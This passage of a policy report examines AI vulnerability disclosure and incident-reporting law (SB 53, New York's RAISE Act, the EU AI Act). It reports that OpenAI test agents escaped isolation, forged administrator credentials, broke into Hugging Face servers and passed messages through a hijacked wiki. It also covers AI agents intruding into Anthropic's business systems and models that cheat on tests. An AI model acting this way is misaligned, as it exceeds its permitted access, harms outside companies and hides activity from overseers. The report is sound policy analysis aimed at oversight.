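4. The two sides settle a publication date. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a repair, and the CERT Coordination Center 45.
5. The maintainer writes, tests and distributes a patch.
6. One or both publish an advisory telling users what to install. The full technical details may follow some weeks later, once most users have had time to install the patch.

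If attackers start using the flaw before the publication date, the finder normally publishes early, because users urgently need the warning and secrecy no longer keeps the flaw from attackers. The date also pressures the maintainer, who might otherwise leave an embarrassing flaw unrepaired for years.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that outsiders find in its systems. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that its models find in open-source software, and in closed-source software that it has permission to test. In the second policy, Anthropic anticipates difficulties from the pace and scale of AI discovery. If a model finds 300 flaws in a project whose volunteers can repair five a week, the repairs will take 60 weeks. A single 90-day disclosure deadline for all 300 would expose more than 230 unrepaired flaws.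 The finder would do better to report the most serious flaws first, supply proposed patches, and start each deadline when the volunteers can reasonably begin work.

Contracts can also restrict disclosure. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find vulnerabilities. The original agreements contained confidentiality protections that the partners had asked for, according to a spokesperson in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the terms to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the norms of responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026). In a letter quoted by Tech Brew, Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no one should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He is right about warnings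 to the people who can repair a flaw, but a right to tell anyone immediately would be much harder to defend.

### How well the procedure fits AI

The early steps of disclosure apply to AI with little change. A researcher who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards should tell the developer privately, and the developer should confirm it. The difficulties begin when the developer tries to patch the weakness.

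Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines and then check that it has gone, but AI developers usually cannot find and correct the part of a model that causes a bad answer. They can retrain the model, filter its outputs, restrict access or watch for misuse, and each of these may reduce the problem without removing it. If a repair cuts a safeguard's failure rate from 10% of attempts to 1%, the safeguard still has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^300). For a flaw that could contribute to a catastrophe, a 1% failure rate may be far too high. The person reporting a flaw and the developer therefore need to agree on what counts as a repair before they can agree on a publication date.

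The same weakness may also affect several companies' models, because developers use similar data and training methods. Telling only one of them leaves the others exposed, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details before publication, the chance of a leak is about 18% with 10 recipients and 64% with 50. A coordinator could limit the risk by giving full details only to developers whose models probably have the flaw and a short warning to the rest. None of the three state laws creates one. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no one can make them install a fix.

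*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), a paper by specialists in security, machine learning, law and policy, proposes three changes. First, researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of engagement, so that developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily. Second, developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, not just conventional security bugs, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Third, shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone it may affect, since flaws can transfer between models. The third is the hardest to build, because competitors would have to trust whoever ran it, and anyone who broke in would find flaws in many companies' models at once.

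The European code adopts part of this approach for independent external evaluators. A signatory promises not to retaliate against them if they avoid disrupting the service, protect users' data and follow its disclosure procedure, among other conditions. The signatory cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk. That exception is sensible, but it could apply to almost any serious flaw that has no fix, and the developer has an interest in reading it broadly. A better rule would let an independent coordinator decide on any extension.

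### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld about cryptography

Two events in late 2026 show what is at stake in choosing whether to publish a security weakness or keep it secret. The first began when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) published the companies' joint statement on December 5. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics of a method that many products share, no single manufacturer can patch them. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

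The companies promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly advised moving to the newer standards immediately. The companies confirmed in a statement that the weaknesses exist, but do not affect the government's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access to the findings, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

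No disclosure law required any of this. SB 53 might require the companies to assess a model's ability to break cryptography as a catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to report the broken cryptography to anyone. The Cyber Resilience Act would require a report only if attackers exploited the weakness in a manufacturer's product.

A standard 90-day deadline would have been too short. It would end on March 2, 2027, if counted from the NSA's announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew of the problem before almost anyone, expect to finish moving their own systems to new standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Many hospitals and local governments will surely take longer. The move also doesn't protect messages that someone intercepted and stored beforehand, so publishing the method could expose their contents even after the move.

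Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, and organisations must decide how quickly to spend money based on a brief statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Anthropic had handled an earlier set of findings more openly. In November it published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, including a new attack. Because the work was public, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, could examine it. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack did not break the US standards.

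The companies' statement cites an argument by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She also called for careful disclosure (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Her argument supports continuing the research, but not necessarily publishing its methods. However, if adversaries are likely to find the same weaknesses, withholding the methods does little more than give people time to move to new standards.

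The distinction between research and publication matters because The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed this on December 8. The joint statement announced no pause. A pause would reduce the chance of a leak, but it would also stop defenders from finding the next weakness.

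Withholding the methods while announcing the remedy looks like the right choice for now, but the companies set no date for publication and announced no outside review. They could set a date to reconsider publication and show the methods to a few independent cryptographers, who would publish only their conclusions about severity.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

The second event was a more conventional security flaw, and the main dispute is over how its finder behaved. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. The Washington Post first reported the break-in in October 2026 after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the Post's article in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

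Cathedral said its agents found a way in within 12 hours while working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. By its account, they exploited weaknesses in widely used business software from other suppliers and reached meeting records, salaries, job offers and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral concluded that flaws in ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. It said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

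Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said that Cathedral had turned to the suppliers' tools after failing for days to break into Anthropic's own software, and had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done.

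Both companies have a commercial interest in their version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and the government, and Anthropic's customers trust it with sensitive data. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He judged that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he said many companies struggle with this. His opinion supports the claim that the weakness existed, but does not settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

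Publication was easier to justify here than for the cryptography. Anthropic had closed the route and disabled the software until its suppliers confirmed a repair, so a general account gave attackers little help. It also warned other companies to check their own suppliers. The dispute over conduct shows why bounty rules need to be precise. Anthropic tells researchers in its programme to use identifiable accounts and label their traffic, which helps a company distinguish research from a real attack. Rules for AI agents should also require a complete log of their actions, so that a neutral reviewer could settle a dispute like this one.

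The case also shows that the duty to describe weight security is narrow. Personnel and sales systems hold no weights, so a framework could satisfy SB 53 without mentioning the suppliers whose software Cathedral used. But internal messages about advanced models could help a thief work out where the weights are and who has access to them. A careful developer would cover such suppliers in its framework without naming their products.

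### Who should be told what, and when

In the table, entries that begin with the name of a law or code are existing duties for the companies it covers. The other entries are recommendations.

| Weakness | People to tell first, in private | Regulator or government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw that could expose weights | Security staff and the supplier of any faulty software, at once | EU code: security measures in the Model Report by launch; theft of weights within five days | State laws: general security practices in the safety framework. Lessons from a flaw only after its repair |
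| Flaw in a model's safeguards | The developer at once; then other developers whose models probably share the flaw | EU code: updated Model Report if the flaw undermines the case for accepting the risks | Severity and affected models once protections are in place; no working method while the flaw remains |
| Dangerous behaviour by a model | Anyone whose systems it has affected, at once; then developers of similar models | State laws: summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months. EU code: relevant test results by launch | State laws: summary of risk assessments and results at release |
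| Flaw in another company's software | The maintainer, as soon as the finder has confirmed it | Cyber Resilience Act: early warning from the manufacturer within 24 hours of learning of active exploitation | Advisory with the patch and details some weeks later; an earlier warning if attackers are using the flaw |
| Flaw in widely used cryptography | Standards bodies and a few independent cryptographers, once the finder has confirmed it | Security agencies at the same time; then operators of critical systems, with instructions for replacing it | The remedy as soon as it is ready; the method after critical systems have moved, with a date set in advance for reviewing the delay |

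## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

Once a weakness or a dangerous behaviour has led to an actual event, the developer may have only a few days to work out whether it must tell the authorities. It can take six questions in order:

1. Is the model covered? The state laws apply to frontier models, whether or not the developer has released them. The EU's duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk once they are on the EU market.
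2. Does the event fit a kind of incident that the law lists?
3. When did the company know enough for the deadline to start running?
4. Which authority receives the report?
5. What must the report contain?
6. Who may read it afterwards?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the developer has no duty to report, though California still encourages reports about models below its compute threshold.

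It can be unclear whether an incident during training must be reported. SB 53 covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model breaks out of its test environment a third of the way through a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations, its developer is already covered, but training has used only about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the statute read literally requires no report. A developer would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the act requires courts to construe it liberally.

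### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of event that count as a *critical safety incident*:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | On the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
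| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* include the same four kinds.

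Because of the injury requirement, none of the three laws would make a developer report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. This would be true even if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world. The state would probably know about the theft before the developer had to report it.

Under the reporting rule, property damage counts only at the billion-dollar level. Press summaries can mislead on this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that companies must generally report when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to "injuries or damages". SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition of an incident, which includes thefts of weights that cause any property damage and covers all foundation models. But that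 definition only helps to decide which employees the chapter protects.

### Deadlines and what starts them

| Law or code | Event | Deadline | Starts when the developer | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
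| Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learns facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovers the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
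| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | As above | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above | AI Office |

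Under California's wording, a company could delay reporting by arguing that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers concluded that the event met every part of the definition. New York's second trigger prevents this delay, because the 72 hours can start while the company is still investigating. Suppose engineers see the decisive logs at 9 a.m. on Monday and a review committee confirms their conclusion on Friday. New York's deadline would have passed on Thursday morning, while in California the company might claim that it had 15 days from Friday.

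The 24-hour notice goes to whoever can respond to the danger, which may not be the office that handles ordinary reports. SB 53 is unclear on whether a developer that has called the police must still file with the Office of Emergency Services. Morrison Foerster reads the Illinois notice as a separate duty. Filing both the notice and the ordinary report is the safe course in all three states.

### What a report contains and who may read it

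A California or New York report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. A developer could fit this into a paragraph. It may file an amended report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what an official would want to know after a serious breach: how hard it was for the model to get past its restrictions, what instructions and incentives it had, how long the company took to notice, and whether the company had seen anything similar before. The state forms don't cover any of this, and the state laws give officials no specific power to demand it after receiving a short report.

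The EU requires more. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Under the code of practice, a company updates its first report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

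The public cannot obtain the state reports through records requests. Before California officials pass a report to another part of government, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. When New York's office shares a report, the statute also exempts the shared copy from disclosure. The federal Freedom of Information Act and its exemptions, rather than state law, govern any copy held by a federal agency. A developer may still publish its own account of an incident.

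The anonymised annual reports may not hide which company had an incident, because the law covers so few companies. If California lists one incident in a year when a single company's breach was in the news for months, readers will know which company it was.

### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach is the best available test of these rules because both companies have described it at length. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to cut the models off from the internet.

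Agents running on the models got around that isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. OpenAI reported in a separate technical report that between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

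Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts publicly, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It had used more than 17,000 recorded events to identify the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but did not know which model the system ran on.

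For a reporting deadline, what matters is when OpenAI knew:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test; staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and took it offline |
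| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 19 | A new alert led to a wider investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and told the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

If the breach was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, California's deadline was August 4. New York's deadline would have been July 23 had its rule been in force. But New York's reporting period can begin when a company has the relevant facts, even if it has not yet connected them. If what responders found on July 5 had been enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers.

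None of the statutes explains whether a company "learns" a fact when one engineer does or only when the fact reaches someone with authority. OpenAI, for example, says the significance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July 5 response, although another team had seen the board in May. Drafters should settle this question, and the better rule would treat the company as knowing what any employee who monitors or runs the model as part of their job knows. Otherwise, a company gets more time to report if its internal communication is poor.

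Outside investigators could not fully resolve the matter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to July 13, which leaves out every warning before the tests resumed.

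### Did California's law require a report?

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The interpretation below is based on the statute and the published facts, and the officials may have reasoned differently.

Three of the four kinds of incident clearly do not fit. Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, which rules out the kinds concerning stolen weights and loss of control. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the three ways a catastrophic risk can arise, but nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

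The fourth kind, deception, is a closer call. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements and find some uncertainty in each.

*Deceptive techniques against the developer.* They wrote in July, when little was public, and thought the models might have used every available means without trying to hide it. The August reports add evidence on both sides. Agents forged administrator credentials, and presenting a false credential to get past a control is deception in the ordinary sense. But the agents do not seem to have concealed their reasoning. OpenAI found that its reasoning monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

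The behaviour must have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. This element is probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of assigned targets inside a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack another company.

*Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a breach with limited financial harm falls far short of mass injury. But the statutory test is whether the model's conduct "demonstrates" increased risk, which it could do by revealing a danger that already existed. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. A lawyer could cite that admission as strong support for a duty to report.

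So the text allows the officials' conclusion but doesn't require it. The deeper fault, as Arnold and Llerena point out, is that a developer must already understand an incident well to tell whether the law calls for a report, even though the report is meant to help people understand the incident.

California could also have learned of the breach from the summaries that large developers must send it about the risks of using their own models internally. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its safety committees would review the incident under its Preparedness Framework. If that review assessed catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to send the state a summary even if it did not have to report the incident. Separately, the attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

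### Why OpenAI told the European authorities

OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The AI Act's definition of a *serious incident*, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents that lead directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar damage threshold. It doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, but the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. Counted from July 20, the deadline was July 25.

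Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies only once a model is on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for this breach never was. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement strengthens the case for a duty to report, since OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have reasonably argued that it had no duty to report the breach to the AI Office. The state laws avoid this gap because they cover frontier models that nobody outside the company can use.

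A second incident shows how vague the act's own deadline is. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5 and later filed a report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear whether any of the code's deadlines applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm.

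### Proposed repairs

Most of the proposals would require reports of some *near misses*, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have resulted in harm but did not. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) makes seven recommendations. For each one, the right-hand column gives a relevant fact from the two incidents.

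| GovAI's recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Agents took control of an internal OpenAI service in June without harming an outsider |
| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The message board first appeared in training runs in May |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research examined |
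| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face published its account without knowing whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI kept the storage of the service it took offline, but no AI incident law told it to |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI's disclosures came before a state investigation |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI published its plan voluntarily |

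The first two recommendations would do the most to inform officials, but "could have resulted in harm" is too loose for a statute because it describes almost every failed safety test. A workable trigger would name an observable event, such as a model gaining access to a system that its developer had not authorised it to use, or any unauthorised copying of weights. An engineer can check for either in logs, without deciding whether a model was deceptive or what the event reveals about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That is the right aim, but a company can't apply it without detailed regulations, so Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have the power to write them.

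OpenAI has asked California for a narrower change. It wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI would limit these incidents to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

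The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach but may be too narrow for other incidents. The agents on the German wiki may not have compromised anything confidential, so that incident might not count. The June takeover of OpenAI's internal service involved no third party's data, so it would count only if officials interpreted "could" broadly. Theft of OpenAI's own weights would fall outside the definition. Monitoring is an improvement because a company can't report what it doesn't notice, but the law would still need to clearly require companies to tell the state what they find.

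Quiroz-Gutierrez reports another objection, that the extra rules could protect OpenAI's lead by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, so the suspicion is understandable. The Legislature could mostly address this objection by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers.

Senator Wiener told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. He is partly right, because under that bill OpenAI would not have needed to decide whether its agents were deceptive. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behaviour, the escape of its weights or a critical failure of controls demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the breach increased the risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, which is much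 like the hardest element of SB 53's test.

### The case for a narrow duty

A broad duty to report incidents could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. AI agents often try forbidden shortcuts. In a report that Arnold and Llerena quote, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a week and agents tried something forbidden in one of every thousand, it would have to file 1,000 reports a week. At 15 minutes per report, reading them would take 250 hours a week, or about six full-time staff for one company.

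The number of reports depends largely on what triggers the duty to report. By late July, OpenAI's review had found that its models had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and on a few more accounts in other evaluations. A duty limited to unauthorised access to outside systems would have produced perhaps ten reports from that review. Developers could report routine attempts as quarterly counts, which would show whether such attempts were becoming more common.

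Short deadlines also produce mistakes. On July 21 OpenAI called the main model "pre-release", and a week later it explained the model was an internal prototype it never planned to release. That difference matters a good deal under EU law. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the company has contained the problem, so that engineers don't have to write for regulators during an emergency.

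A more serious objection is that penalties could make companies less candid. OpenAI disclosed its role one day after discovering its connection to the attack, far sooner than the 15 days California allows. A company that expected penalties might have had lawyers review every sentence first. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and someone would probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually. In the German wiki case, where no victim had come forward, OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before the company said anything. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best when an incident is already public, which is when a reporting law is least useful.

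Legal exposure gives companies a reason not to report in either case. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The Commission offers weaker protection. It states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator can still use the facts in the report.

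A safe harbour should protect only the act of reporting. If a developer reports promptly and fully, California could agree not to use the report as evidence when seeking a penalty. The developer would lose that protection if it hid facts, and it would remain liable to anyone it had harmed. California could not bind the Federal Trade Commission or foreign regulators, so a company with a serious incident would still have reasons to hesitate to report it.

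### How aviation collects near misses

American aviation has run a safe harbour of this kind for 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. The state AI laws leave developers in much the same position, without a system for warning one another.

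The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs it because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who files within ten days of an unintentional violation can normally avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Operators must separately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents.

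The system receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year, while American civil aviation has about 1,200 accidents, a ratio of around 80 to one. Not every report describes a near miss, so the ratio is only a guide, but an AI law that required reports only after injuries would collect only the equivalent of the accidents. Figures from medicine also show more harmless events than harmful ones, though the ratio varies widely. Paper Notes, a site that summarises research, cites hospital studies in which 82% of safety events caused no injury, which implies only four or five harmless events for each harmful one. It also cites an estimate of 300 near misses for every harmful event. The figures may differ because of what each study counted, since staff can log only the near misses they notice.

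Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people can file an aviation report, so removing the name usually hides the author. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the details of a large incident would identify the company. The aviation system also relies on reports from individuals, while the AI laws rely mainly on reports from companies. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who noticed an odd message board during a training run might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a near miss often involves none.

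A state that wanted both kinds of information could require companies to report a short list of events to the regulator, and let any employee of a developer report near misses confidentially to a separate body that cannot impose fines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to consider mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together. According to Paper Notes, it finds that few systems pursue both learning and accountability in practice, which is a good reason to give the two jobs to different institutions.

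## Checking disclosures and penalising false or missing ones

Developers write almost every document the state laws require, so someone else has to check whether they are true and complete. A missing document can be harder to notice than a false one. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without a transparency report, but only the Office of Emergency Services knows whether a company sent it a summary about internal use. If a company conceals an incident, perhaps nobody outside the company knows that a report is due.

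| Check | What it can see | Who controls what becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a developer's statements | Published documents, and whatever victims and researchers have found | Anyone can publish the comparison |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the employee's job gives access to | State officials; the public gets a yearly anonymised report |
| Subpoenas | Internal records, if the company hands them over or a court makes it do so | The attorney general, mainly by filing a lawsuit |
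| Outside auditors | In Illinois, unredacted documents from 2028 | The developer publishes a redacted report |
| Evaluators inside the company | Whatever their agreement covers, including unreleased models | The evaluator, subject to redactions and sometimes delays |

### What SB 53 counts as a false statement

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also must not misstate how they have carried out their safety frameworks. In AGORA's copy of the statute, neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the ...". The Legislature added this exception late, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the amendments.

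The exception requires both honesty and reasonable grounds. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, announces that its model fell below its second biological threshold. If its staff ran the promised tests carefully but a fault in the scoring software emerged a year later, the exception should protect the company. If its chief executive sincerely believed the claim but never asked for the results, the statement was honest but not reasonable. If Larkfield ran the test five times and published only the lowest score, the announcement could be literally true but still misleading.

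To rely on the exception, a developer should therefore keep a dated file of the evidence behind each public claim, because the question will be what it knew when it made the claim. The exception does not protect a company that avoids looking for evidence, since a claim without evidence is hard to call reasonable. A company that makes no claim is safer, unless it should have included the information in one of the required documents.

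### Comparing a developer's statements

The easiest check is to compare a company's documents with each other, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of leaving out promised assessments. The comparison can also cover what a company tells different audiences. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on a public disclosure in September. Two months later, California alleged that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control.

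This method finds contradictions, but it cannot show which of two statements is false, and it misses a company that gives the same false account everywhere. Regulators could make better comparisons than the public because they hold confidential documents. From 2027 a large developer will send summaries on internal use to three states, and nothing ensures that the three versions match. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. California's officials lack New York's clear authority to share the summaries, so the exchange might at first run in one direction.

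New York has also made it easy to spot a missing ownership statement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state's office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required statement. Now that the registration portal is open, a journalist can compare the list with the companies known to have frontier models, although this will not catch a company that nobody realises is covered. A developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus the fees it owes. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties for false statements, missing reports and breaches of frameworks, so the attorney general's new enforcement unit handles these more serious failures.

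### What SB 53 does for whistleblowers

Employees can know things that their company hasn't disclosed. SB 53 protects those who work on critical safety risks when they report concerns. According to CalMatters, they may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act.

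The second ground is more useful for checking disclosures, because the employee does not have to show that anybody is in danger. If Larkfield's framework promises an outside evaluator 15 working days and the evaluator gets 12, an engineer on the safety team who knows this can report it. Journalists are not on the list of recipients, so an employee who goes to a newspaper would have to rely on other laws.

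A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who believe in good faith that something is wrong. Morrison Foerster (2025) adds that the whistleblower must receive monthly updates on the investigation, and that covered staff must receive and acknowledge a notice of their rights every year. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, lists a quarterly briefing for officers and directors. It reports that courts in retaliation cases can shift the burden of proof to the employer, issue fast temporary orders and award attorney's fees.

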